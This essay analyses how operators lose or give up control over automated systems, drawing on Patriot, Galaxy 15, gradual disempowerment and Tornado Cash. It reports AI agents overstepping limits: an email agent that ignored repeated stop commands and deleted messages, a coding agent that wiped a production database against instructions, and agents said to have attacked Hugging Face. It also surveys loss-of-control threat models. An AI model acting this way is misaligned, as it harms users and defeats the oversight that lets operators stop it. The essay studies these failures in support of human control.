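# Irreversible Abdication of Human Control over Automated Systems

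## What it means to lose the ability to intervene

Automated systems trade shares, keep satellites in place, run power stations and aim missiles. Each has an operator, the person or organisation responsible for running it and entitled to override it. Operators sometimes keep this right but lose the ability to use it, whether for a few minutes, for months or, occasionally, for good. Often they do not notice until they need it. Abdication means that operators gave up this ability themselves, either by deciding to or by gradually letting it lapse, while the system could still act.

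A small example of losing the ability to intervene in a running system occurred in February 2026. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, was using an AI agent called OpenClaw (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reposted her account with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 in the evening she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and to stop again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing deletion commands despite the messages she typed on her phone, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports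 that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that it deleted the whole inbox.

The ability to intervene has four parts. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act so that the system's behaviour changes. All of this has to happen before serious harm occurs, so the condition is a sum:

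time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The left-hand side is the time to intervene. The time to harm runs from the start of the fault until the damage becomes unacceptable. Yue had decided what she wanted within about a minute of her first message. She worked out the cause only afterwards. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the session, and the condensed version lost her instruction. But stopping a program takes much less diagnosis than repairing it. Her difficulty was in acting on her decision, and she had it only when using her phone.

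Any of the four can fail while the other three are sound. Noticing can fail after a long period without trouble. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years around the Patriot air defence system, observes that such periods lull crews into skipping checks they would otherwise make. Diagnosis fails when the operator can see the display but cannot tell that it is wrong, as when a Patriot crew in 2003 fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy jet. Deciding can fail because nobody has the authority or because a group cannot agree. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) says that one way to lose control is for a society to become unable to decide collectively to shut its AI systems off.

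The clearest case of an operator that understood a problem but could not act on it is the television satellite Galaxy 15. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to its owner, Intelsat, and began to drift along the crowded belt of geostationary orbit with its transmitters on. Intelsat wanted to move the satellite or switch off its broadcasting equipment. *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (The Space Review, 2010) reports that the company sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands, then a stronger signal meant to overload the power system and force a shutdown. Neither worked. The hundreds of dead objects drifting through the same region are mainly a collision hazard, but Galaxy 15 was still broadcasting and could interfere with every working satellite it passed.

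### In the loop and on the loop

Hawley describes a continuum from manual control to full autonomy. With in-the-loop control, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. With on-the-loop control, which he also calls supervisory control, the system runs everything automatically while the operator sets goals, watches, and steps in when necessary. He calls systems "near-autonomous" when people monitor them loosely but can still overrule them at critical points. He uses "autonomy" to mean that the system controls all of its own operations without human guidance and nobody can intervene.

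Those definitions leave many intermediate cases unclear. A sharper distinction is what the system does if no person acts. A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person objects. Patriot has a mode of each kind and a switch between them.

Yue's agent went from one end of this scale to the other in one evening. She had set it up with herself in the loop. Once it lost her instruction to wait for approval, she was on the loop, but her objections had no effect, so she was out of the loop until she reached the computer. Nobody had changed a setting, but her right of approval was a sentence in the record that the software was trimming.

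An operator can therefore have full authority to override a system but no practical way to do it. Hawley reports that American rules had required "positive human control" over automated air and missile defences for roughly 20 years, though nobody ever clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, developers and commanders said the requirement was met even when it amounted to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He holds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he doubts that people can reasonably be asked to supervise a complex automated system reliably. This is one man's account, drawn mostly from one weapon, though few people have observed such a weapon for as long.

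Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reach much the same conclusion from the debate over "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013 for autonomous weapons, and it still has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu think it requires more than a right to operate the machine: people must understand how the system reaches its decisions and have means of intervention that work, and responsibility must be traceable to somebody. In their example, when a doctor disputes the conclusion of a medical diagnosis tool, the doctor's correction has to take effect. If the design lets the algorithm overrule that correction, the doctor has only a formal override.

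The obvious way to find out whether an override works is to try it. Yue had done something similar with a test inbox. Her setup worked there for weeks, but the inbox was too small to trigger the step that later lost her instruction.

### What control is

Everything so far concerns one system and the people who run it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) consider control more generally. They argue, with some justification, that most writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and lottery players don't control whether they win, because they can't win reliably.

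On one account, control has four requirements. First, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. Second, there must be a working control loop that repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. Third, the system needs what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to counter the disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a strong heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so a powerful heater configured never to run at full power is in effect a weaker one. Fourth, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole, at least where they affect each other. A delivery company needs its drivers to want the parcels to arrive, but it need not care about their hobbies.

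Any one of several failures can cause a loss of control. A committee can become unable to abandon a goal that no longer makes sense. Sensors can report too late, or the right decision can be carried out at the wrong time. Too many small disturbances at once can overwhelm a system that could handle each one alone. Subordinates can pursue a proxy that has drifted from the real aim.

The four parts of intervention fall mostly inside the control loop, in which the operator senses, decides and intervenes around an automated system. But it is possible to have control without intervening directly, as the delivery company controls its deliveries without steering any of the trucks. For automation, the more important case is being able to intervene without having control. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) for whether a system s can reliably deliver a goal g, yes or no. Somebody is in control of g if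 the answer is yes for at least one system available to them. Suppose a hospital can dispense drugs only through an automated dispensary. It may have an excellent kill switch, a mechanism that halts a system or cuts it off from what it acts on. If staff press it, no s is left, and patients go without their drugs. The hospital can intervene, but it doesn't control the supply of drugs unless it has a fallback, another way of doing the work when the automation is off.

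The definition is very broad, and the paper accepts that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time, with or without advanced AI. It also leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so two observers can disagree about whether an operator is in control without either being plainly wrong. The ability to intervene is narrower and easier to check, because it depends on whether the stop arrives in time.

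### Giving control away, and having it taken

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually brings to mind a system that escapes its limits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026) describes a real escape in which OpenAI agents autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

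People can abdicate control over a system that does exactly what its makers built it to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls something close to this "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. It contrasts this with "active" loss, in which the system undermines human control, and notes that researchers have paid most attention to active loss that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes loss of control as a malfunction and covers human autonomy separately, under systemic risks.

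Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to contain it, from accidental loss, in which people become overdependent on AI systems or the systems interact faster than anybody can oversee. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidental loss well because it stops once the connections that feed it are broken, whereas an adversary adapts to countermeasures. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

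Yue's case was closer to abdication than to escape, though it looks like escape from the screenshot alone. She had kept her only safeguard where the software could discard it, and nothing in her account suggests that the agent was trying to get away from her. People can also lose the ability to intervene because a system simply breaks down, as happened with Galaxy 15.

### Recoverable, entrenched and permanent loss

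Losses also differ in what it takes to get control back.

- In a recoverable loss, control goes for a time and returns with ordinary effort. Yue reached her computer.
- In an entrenched loss, operators could regain control, but only at a cost or delay they are unwilling to bear. Picture a utility that let its manual crews go ten years ago and could train new ones, but never does.
- In a permanent loss, nobody any longer has the means to change or stop the system. A smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, is an example if its authors published it with no way to alter or halt it.

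Official definitions differ on what counts as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The EU Code's wording covers that case. The 2025 Safety Report's wording does not, because it required "no clear path to regaining control" and regaining control was simple. It was less clear whether that wording covered cases where recovery was possible but very costly. The 2026 wording, which Gruetzemacher quotes, includes them by covering cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". That comes close to entrenched and permanent loss, except that entrenchment depends on what operators are willing to pay, so a loss can be entrenched even when the cost of recovery is modest, if nobody will pay it.

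It is hard to judge how recoverable a loss of control is while it is still going on. Two months into the Galaxy 15 episode, The Space Review thought that further attempts to regain control or switch the satellite off were unlikely to succeed. It hoped instead that the satellite would run out of power once the wheels that kept it pointed at Earth saturated and its solar panels turned away from the Sun. Engineers expected this in August, but it happened in December. *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010) reported that the electronics reset on 23 December and the satellite soon began accepting commands. According to Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite*, Intelsat recovered full function and attributed the fault to firmware, though a solar storm had been suspected first. The loss proved recoverable after nearly nine months, but it ended because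 the battery ran down, after commands had failed.

None of these grades measures harm. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as varying in both severity and duration, and Stix and colleagues likewise plot severity and persistence on separate axes. They define persistence as the difficulty of interrupting the harm, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, with the fallen ones staying down. But their graph can't show severity and persistence varying independently. The scenarios they found in the literature contained so little information about persistence that they used a single estimate of economic damage for both axes. All twelve scenarios therefore fall on one line, and the graph can't represent a brief loss of control that does lasting damage.

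Yet in the best-known cases, people regained control but could not undo the harm. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, stopped its runaway software within the hour in 2012, but it never recovered the money, and the loss ended its independence. After Patriot units shot down a second friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force withdrew their authority to fire without its permission, but aircrew had already died. Such cases are good evidence of how control fails, but they do not by themselves prove that it can fail permanently. Evidence of permanence has to come from systems that nobody could take back, and evidence of entrenchment has to come from systems that nobody was willing to take back.

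## How control is given up without anyone deciding to

An entrenched loss of control can rarely be traced to a particular date. At the hospital with the automated dispensary, a series of sensible decisions about staffing, floor space and software is enough to end dispensing by hand permanently, without anyone needing to decide that it should end.

### The dependence cycle

Suppose the hospital installs the machine beside a working pharmacy counter that can take over at any time. At this point control is easy to recover. The next ten years might go like this:

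1. The machine does well. It makes fewer mistakes than the pharmacists, who are still around to catch the ones it makes.
2. The hospital gives it more to do, starting with routine tablets and ending with nearly everything.
3. Managers close the counter, because hardly any prescriptions go through it and another department wants the room.
4. The pharmacists who used to dispense by hand leave or retire. Their replacements know how to run the machine.
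5. Other systems come to depend on it. Purchasing software orders from its stock count, billing reads its log, and the wards stop keeping their own supplies.
6. Somebody finds a fault, and stopping the machine would cost more than putting up with it.

Some invented numbers show what has changed. In the first year, stopping the machine costs $5,000 in overtime. If a fault is going to waste $50,000 worth of drugs before the supplier fixes it, managers will stop the machine. By the tenth year, stopping means cancelled operations and agency pharmacists, and costs $2 million. Managers now let the same fault run. The kill switch works exactly as well as it did in the first year, but they will press it only if

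damage from letting the fault run > cost of stopping

and the right-hand side has grown 400-fold. A bad enough fault would still make them press it, so entrenchment is a matter of degree. At first they would tolerate only faults that cost less than $5,000. Now they tolerate anything up to $2 million.

An operator who wants to keep a manual fallback may find that other people's choices have taken it off the market. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that manufacturers may build self-driving cars without steering wheels and AI-run industrial controls without any interface for people. It also says that shops no longer sell maps or sextants, which is an exaggeration.

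The later changes in the list also speed up the earlier ones. People who rely heavily on a system lose skill and motivation, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns of a loop in which they also get worse at judging how far to trust it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that operators who have become passive supervisors lose the awareness they need to detect anomalies or step in. These operators have little basis for objecting to proposals to give the system more work.

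Lack of practice also distorts the comparison between people and the machine. Say the pharmacists make 2 errors per thousand prescriptions and the machine makes 1. After some years without filling prescriptions, the pharmacists would make 6. The machine hasn't improved, but its advantage has grown from twofold to sixfold, so giving the work back to the pharmacists now looks reckless.

Skills can start to decline before any machine arrives, because firms and individuals stop investing in those they expect AI to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". It leaves fewer skilled people, which makes the replacement more necessary. Stopping an automated system involves a similar loop. The more a stop costs, the less often it happens, so staff get less practice and managers can only guess the cost.

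The good early results may also be misleading. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried that automated systems monitored by former manual operators were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes the passage in discussing cybersecurity staff. If Bainbridge was right, the trial that persuaded the hospital to expand tested the machine together with experienced pharmacists. Ten years later the hospital is running the machine without those pharmacists, an arrangement nobody has tested.

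### Why competition speeds it up

The hospital could interrupt the cycle by opening the counter one day a week. This would cost money every week and earn nothing until the machine failed. A hospital with no rivals might pay for it anyway, but the choice is harder for a firm whose rival doesn't pay, because the firm would then have higher costs than its rival.

Two firms, A and B, share a market worth 20 a year. Each can keep a person who approves every transaction, or drop that check and work faster. If both make the same choice, they split the market evenly, 10 each. If only one drops the check, it takes 15 and leaves 5 for the other. Dropping the check also adds an average of 3 a year to a firm's accident costs. The table lists A's payoff first.

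| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A drops the check** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps the check, A gets 10 by keeping its own and 12 by dropping it. If B drops the check, A gets 5 by keeping its own and 7 by dropping it. So A should drop the check whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. They end up with 7 each, when they could have had 10 each by both keeping the check. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it doesn't require either firm to be careless or short-sighted, since both have correctly counted the harm from accidents.

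More generally, suppose that a firm gains *s* in sales by being the faster one and has accident costs of *c*. Each firm does better by dropping the check whenever *s* is greater than *c*, but if both drop it, both end up worse off whenever *c* is greater than zero. Here *s* is 5 and *c* is 3. If the accidents hurt only outsiders, *c* is zero for the firms, so they still drop the check but end up no worse off.

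Competition doesn't always lead firms to drop the check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual analysis of how AI could cause permanent harm, treats competition as a collective-action problem only under some conditions, noting that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliability can all change the outcome. In the table, a penalty for dropping the check reverses both firms' choice if it is more than 2 (*s* minus *c*). With a penalty of 3, a firm that drops the check alone gets 9 instead of the 10 it would get by keeping it, and a firm that joins its rival in dropping it gets 4 instead of 5, so both firms keep the check and neither pays the penalty.

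Firms also compete again every year. Suppose each keeps the check for as long as the other does, and drops it for good after a breach. A firm that cheats then gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every year after that. If a firm values next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's, cooperation holds when *d* is at least 0.4, which is easy to meet. But if the rival takes *T* years to notice the breach, the condition becomes *d*ᵀ ≥ 0.4. For a delay of five years, *d* has to be at least 0.83, and if the rival never notices, no value is high enough. A human check is easy to fake, because from outside, a firm whose clerk reads every transaction looks much like a firm whose clerk approves them all without reading. Hawley's "warm body" at the Patriot console shows that even a military can treat an operator's presence as a check.

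The table leaves out the dependence cycle, which makes things worse, and counts restoring the check as free. Once both firms have dropped the check, restoring it together would be worth 3 a year to each of them. If rehiring and retraining cost 20, this takes nearly seven years to pay off, and the cost rises as the people who remember the old procedure leave. A truce that would have cost nothing at the start can therefore become too expensive for either firm to accept, and firms that became dependent because of competition can stay dependent after it ends.

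A competitor that drops human checks may be only partly automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams are more efficient, they may win even when their output drifts from what people working alone would have valued.

The stakes are higher between states, and nobody can impose a penalty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control over AI altogether in an arms race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk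 that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

### From one organisation to a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues make the best-known argument that something like this could happen to everybody at once. Their argument concerns economies, cultures and states, and it doesn't assume that any AI system seeks power. They call a social system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and they think today's societies are fairly well aligned for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Societies also can't run without people, which they consider easier to overlook. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

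If AI systems do the work that people do now, governments will need people less, and people will lose some of the influence that came from being needed. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. One with automated police has less reason to fear that officers will disobey. People could still vote, but they would have much less power to make the government respect the result.

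The hospital lost an alternative way of doing the work, whereas in the societal version people lose their bargaining power, because they were the alternative.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one part of society to rescue another only moves the problem. If the state taxed the machines and paid everybody an income, for example, people would depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies that profit from automation would have the money and the motive to influence law and public opinion. In the milder outcome, economic statistics look excellent and people are rich but have little say. In the severe one, people can't compete with AI systems for land and energy. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

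Hendrycks and colleagues put more weight on what would be lost by stopping. In their account of "erosion of control", AI-managed businesses move so fast that only more AI can keep up, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off would take away people's livelihoods. Armed forces can't withdraw either, because a rival would outmatch them. All of this happens through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". The same document calls AI-enabled weapons, and careful use of AI in military command, increasingly essential for military strength. Hendrycks and colleagues are themselves responding to the pressure they describe, which is some evidence that it is real.

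They compare automated systems to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people do control power grids. Utilities can disconnect one district to save the rest, regulators set the rules, and engineers restart the system after a blackout. Society depends on the grid about as much as it depends on anything, and people have kept control of it because it is divided into sections and they still know how to run it. The example shows that a complete shutdown can become too harmful to be an option, but not that dependence by itself takes control away.

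Dependence on AI systems is also dangerous because someone else may switch them off. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues define AI lock-in as reliance so heavy that people lose skills, function less well on their own and become vulnerable when AI systems are unavailable or compromised. They think it is already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and they worry about service disruptions and geopolitical conflict. A country in this position can't switch off its AI systems without serious harm, but a foreign supplier may be able to switch them off at any time.

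The most useful test for all of these arguments comes from Sienicki and Sienicki, who ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not just whether people keep a nominal right to withdraw it. They list six things that determine whether people can intervene. Four concern stopping the system: whether people can locate the process, observe what it does, find somebody with authority to act, and isolate the parts that matter. The other two are how much depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. A kill switch helps with isolation, but the dependence cycle mostly worsens the last two, so an operator can test the switch every month and miss the problem.

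### What people have observed

The early part of the cycle, in which machines do well and organisations use them more, is ordinary. There is also direct evidence of skill loss. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites medical studies in which reliance on AI diagnostics reduced practitioners' ability to work independently. As for alternatives disappearing, navigation by map and by the stars has declined, but cars without steering wheels are still mostly a prediction.

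There is less evidence for the complete chain, in which an organisation could once have stopped a system easily but later finds a serious fault and keeps it running because so much has since been built on top of it. Kim and colleagues work from detailed scenarios, Hendrycks and colleagues from a short argument and an analogy, and Sienicki and Sienicki present a framework without estimates. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that the risk of human extinction from AI is mostly described in vague terms, and that writers rarely lay out step by step how present systems would lead there. He includes gradual loss of control among the six catastrophic risks he tries to map this way. The dependence cycle is still specific enough to check, since an operator can ask each year what it would lose by stopping the system.

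For whole societies, the best evidence in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil revenue or similar income more than on taxing its citizens. Such governments can ignore their people more easily, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. By contrast, South Korea and Taiwan needed an educated population, and became democracies after about two generations. Both cases support the claim that people have influence because they are needed. But in a rentier state most people lose influence to the rulers, their families and the army, who keep plenty of power, so it is not a precedent for everybody losing influence to machines.

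The steady 60% labour share is evidence that economies need people, but also that a century of automation barely changed this. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, while AI may compete with people at almost all cognitive work. Their conclusion depends heavily on this difference, and also on people failing to resist in time and being unable to regain control afterwards.

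Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failure to recover control by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why control would remain impossible to restore. Nearly everything in the dependence cycle produces entrenched loss. That loss becomes permanent only if the necessary knowledge disappears everywhere or those who benefit from the system become able to block every attempt to restore control.

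### Replies

Organisations do reverse automation, as the US Air Force did with Patriot in 2003. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the training back years later because it worried about relying on satellites. These cases count against the claim that the cycle runs only one way. But both reversals were fairly easy, because Patriot commanders were already there to take over the firing decision, and the Navy could still get sextants and textbooks. A reversal after the last expert had retired would be much stronger evidence, but such cases are much harder to find.

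Markets and law can also give organisations a financial reason to keep fallbacks. An insurer could charge a hospital less if it proved each year that it could dispense medicines by hand, and a regulator could make that proof a condition of the hospital's licence. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that aviation, nuclear power and medicine have all developed standards for managing hazards, but add that past adaptation doesn't guarantee that the next one will be adequate or on time. At present, some costs discourage employers from keeping a person in the loop. Kulveit and colleagues observe that human labour comes with payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs.

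Another reply is that automation is often safer than the people it replaces. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) lays out the argument that if AI systems make better decisions than people, they will come to make most decisions, and humans will lose control of the future. It lists as a key counterargument that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far better than they are, even when it makes many "decisions" in carrying out their wishes. This is a good reason to let the dispensary do the work. If it prevents fifteen serious errors a year, the hospital should use it. Whether to keep the counter as well is a separate question that depends on how often the machine fails and how long patients can wait. Sometimes the fallback is so dangerous that an operator should deliberately decide to give it up.

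In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the story either need AI systems that don't do what people want or end with power concentrated among a few people. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and Davidson asks why they would let competition strip them of power when honest AI advisers could warn them. Because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, they meet the condition under which cooperation can survive in the payoff table. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from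 misaligned AI.

Owning something is different from directing it. Property rights last only while a state enforces them, and someone who can no longer work would have no other means of support if enforcement stopped. Formal power doesn't guarantee control either. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in His Majesty's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. An AI system that serves an institution faithfully could leave the institution's nominal head in a similar position. However, the British example is weak evidence that rulers gradually lose power without noticing, because English kings lost theirs through a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

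Davidson seems right that the paper doesn't show how the last few dozen people would lose control. This matters less for everyone else, because they would have lost control either way, and he finds that part of the argument much more convincing. He also built a stronger version of the argument, with about twenty AI companies, several rival blocs and AI systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. In this version, people gradually adopt beliefs that justify handing over more control, and he found it more convincing than he had expected.

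In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios count only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they leave out people who organise, resist and change course, and so show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to weaken it by shaping politics and culture. Jedlička's historical comparisons, which he describes as mainly heuristic, make an unopposed slide look unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed.

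Both critics suggest that people would respond as the trouble became visible. Davidson adds that because the process is gradual, much of the work can wait until society understands it better and has powerful AI to help. That is reasonable if turning back stays about equally hard over time. In the dependence cycle it gets harder every year, and fastest while the results are good and nobody has a reason to look for problems. The hospital's managers understood their machine far better in the tenth year than in the first, but by then stopping it cost them $2 million.

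## Deciding whether to give up control on purpose

The hospital never decided to do without its pharmacists, but an operator that faces the question early enough has three options. It can keep doing the work by hand. It can delegate revocably, giving the task to a machine but keeping a working way to take it back. Or it can delegate permanently, with no override or fallback, which is cheaper and occasionally safer.

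### What a way back is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why it is valuable to keep a choice open, thinking mainly about land. If a government floods a valley for a dam, it can't get the valley back, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later, when it knows more about what the valley is worth. Planners who go by today's best estimate and ignore that they will learn more choose the irreversible option too often.

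The same reasoning applies to automation. Suppose a machine earns its operator 10 per period and manual work earns 4. In the second of two periods, the machine has a 10% chance of malfunctioning and costing the operator 60 instead. An operator that can take back control foresees the malfunction and does the work by hand for that period.

| | Period one | Period two, no fault (90%) | Period two, fault (10%) | Expected total |
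|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Permanent delegation | 10 | 10 | −60 | 13 |
| Revocable delegation | 10 | 10 | 4 | 19.4 |

Permanent delegation is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 13, and revocable delegation is worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 19.4. The operator should therefore pay at most the difference, 6.4, for the fallback. The whole difference comes from the bad case, where the fallback lets the operator earn 4 instead of losing 60. More generally, if a fault has probability *p* and causes a loss of *L*, and manual work earns *m*, the fallback is worth *p* × (*m* + *L*).

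Permanent delegation still beats manual work by 13 to 8, and would until the chance of a fault passed about 17%. So a manager who compares only the machine with the people will correctly choose the machine, but may then remove the fallback without realising that this is a separate decision.

Most of the 6.4 depends on knowing when to switch. Suppose the operator can go back to manual work but gets no warning of a fault. In period two the machine is worth 3 on average (9 minus 6) and manual work is worth 4, so the operator's best plan is to switch back every time, for a total of 14. That is only 1 more than permanent delegation yields. The warning adds the other 5.4, which is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. An operator that keeps its manual crews but neglects its monitoring therefore loses most of the benefit of having a fallback.

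The example overstates the value of the fallback because it assumes that the operator notices the fault before it does any damage and switches instantly. If half the damage happened first, and no time remained to earn anything by hand, the fallback would save only 30 and be worth 3. If it had an even chance of working when needed, and the full loss of 60 occurred when it failed, it would be worth 3.2. The example also leaves out false alarms and the cost of upkeep, which tends to grow as an organisation gradually comes to depend on the automated system.

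Other omissions make the fallback look less valuable than it is. Comparing averages works for an operator that can absorb a loss of 60, but a firm that would go bankrupt from such a loss should pay more than 6.4 to avoid it. The 10% chance of failure is also an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure for a new system. One period without a failure is little evidence, since a machine that fails one period in ten will usually get through the first. If the harm falls on outsiders, the operator will leave it out of its calculation. The table also leaves out the preference people may have for making certain decisions themselves, even when a machine would decide better.

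The table also contains nobody else who might want to use the override, or want the operator to use it.

### When the power to step in is a weakness

The economist Thomas Schelling made the opposite case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). People in a conflict or negotiation can gain by having fewer options, because others adjust to what they can do. One of his examples is the secret ballot. Voters who can't prove how they voted can't sell their votes, and nobody gains by threatening them. The secrecy has to be compulsory, though, because an employer could pressure anyone who was free to show their ballot.

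Keeping an override creates similar problems for an operator. A robber can force a bank manager to open the safe, which is why some banks fit time locks that the manager can't open early. A bribe can achieve the same thing less openly. People may also doubt the promises of an honest operator that has an override. A firm's promise never to touch its customers' deposits is more convincing if the firm has no way to access them.

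To apply Schelling's point to the earlier example, suppose that holding the override creates a 15% chance that somebody seizes or corrupts it, causing harm of 50. This lowers the value of revocable delegation by 7.5, to 11.9, so permanent delegation is now better at 13. The operator should give up the override if the expected harm from its misuse is greater than *p* × (*m* + *L*).

Giving up control influences other people only if they learn about it and believe it before they act. It also works badly when two opponents both do it, because neither can then back down.

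Operators can often choose something between full control and none. They can require several people to approve an intervention, or impose a delay before it takes effect. They can also keep a key that pauses a system but can't redirect it, so that someone who stole the key could cause disruption but couldn't take anything. Smart contract developers have tried most of these arrangements publicly and with real money, sometimes with expensive results.

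### Contracts that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts for hiding who paid whom. Users put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different account. When it launched in August 2019, its developers kept keys that gave them control over users' deposits. They gave up that control in May 2020, as CoinDesk's *Developers of Ethereum Privacy Tool Tornado Cash Smash Their Keys* (2020) reports.

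The developers gave up control in two steps. First, they asked the public to jointly generate the secret data that the system needs at setup. Users withdraw money by proving mathematically that they made a deposit, without revealing which one, and anyone who knew all of the secret data could forge a proof and take other people's money. Each contributor added a secret that they were supposed to destroy, and nobody can reconstruct the whole if even one of them did so. L2BEAT, a site that assesses blockchain systems, counts 1,114 contributions over 10 days, 664 of them anonymous. The second step came eight days after that process ended on 10 May, when an update removed the developers' power to change the contracts. Roman Storm, one of the founders, told CoinDesk that the system was now "completely trustless and unstoppable".

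The timing made sense by Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, because the developers kept control for nine months while they still called the software experimental and had most to learn about its faults. Schelling's reasoning explains why they wanted to give up control at all. Once they did, users no longer had to trust them with the deposits, and nobody could force them to hand the money over. Storm also thought the developers could no longer be blamed for much, since the code ran by itself.

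North Korean hackers laundered stolen money through the pools without exploiting a fault in the code, and in August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed it to block foreign "property", which has to be something a person can own. The court reasoned that nobody could own the unchangeable contracts because nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them.

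A lower court had sided with the Treasury, comparing the contracts to a vending machine. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Even if the developers wanted to keep the North Koreans out, he wrote, they "would be powerless to stop them". The Treasury could not stop them either, because the contracts kept working during the sanctions for anyone with an internet connection, including the hackers. Law-abiding users risked liability if a stranger sent them money through the system. Willett accepted that uncontrollable technology has "real-world downsides", but left it to Congress to change the law.

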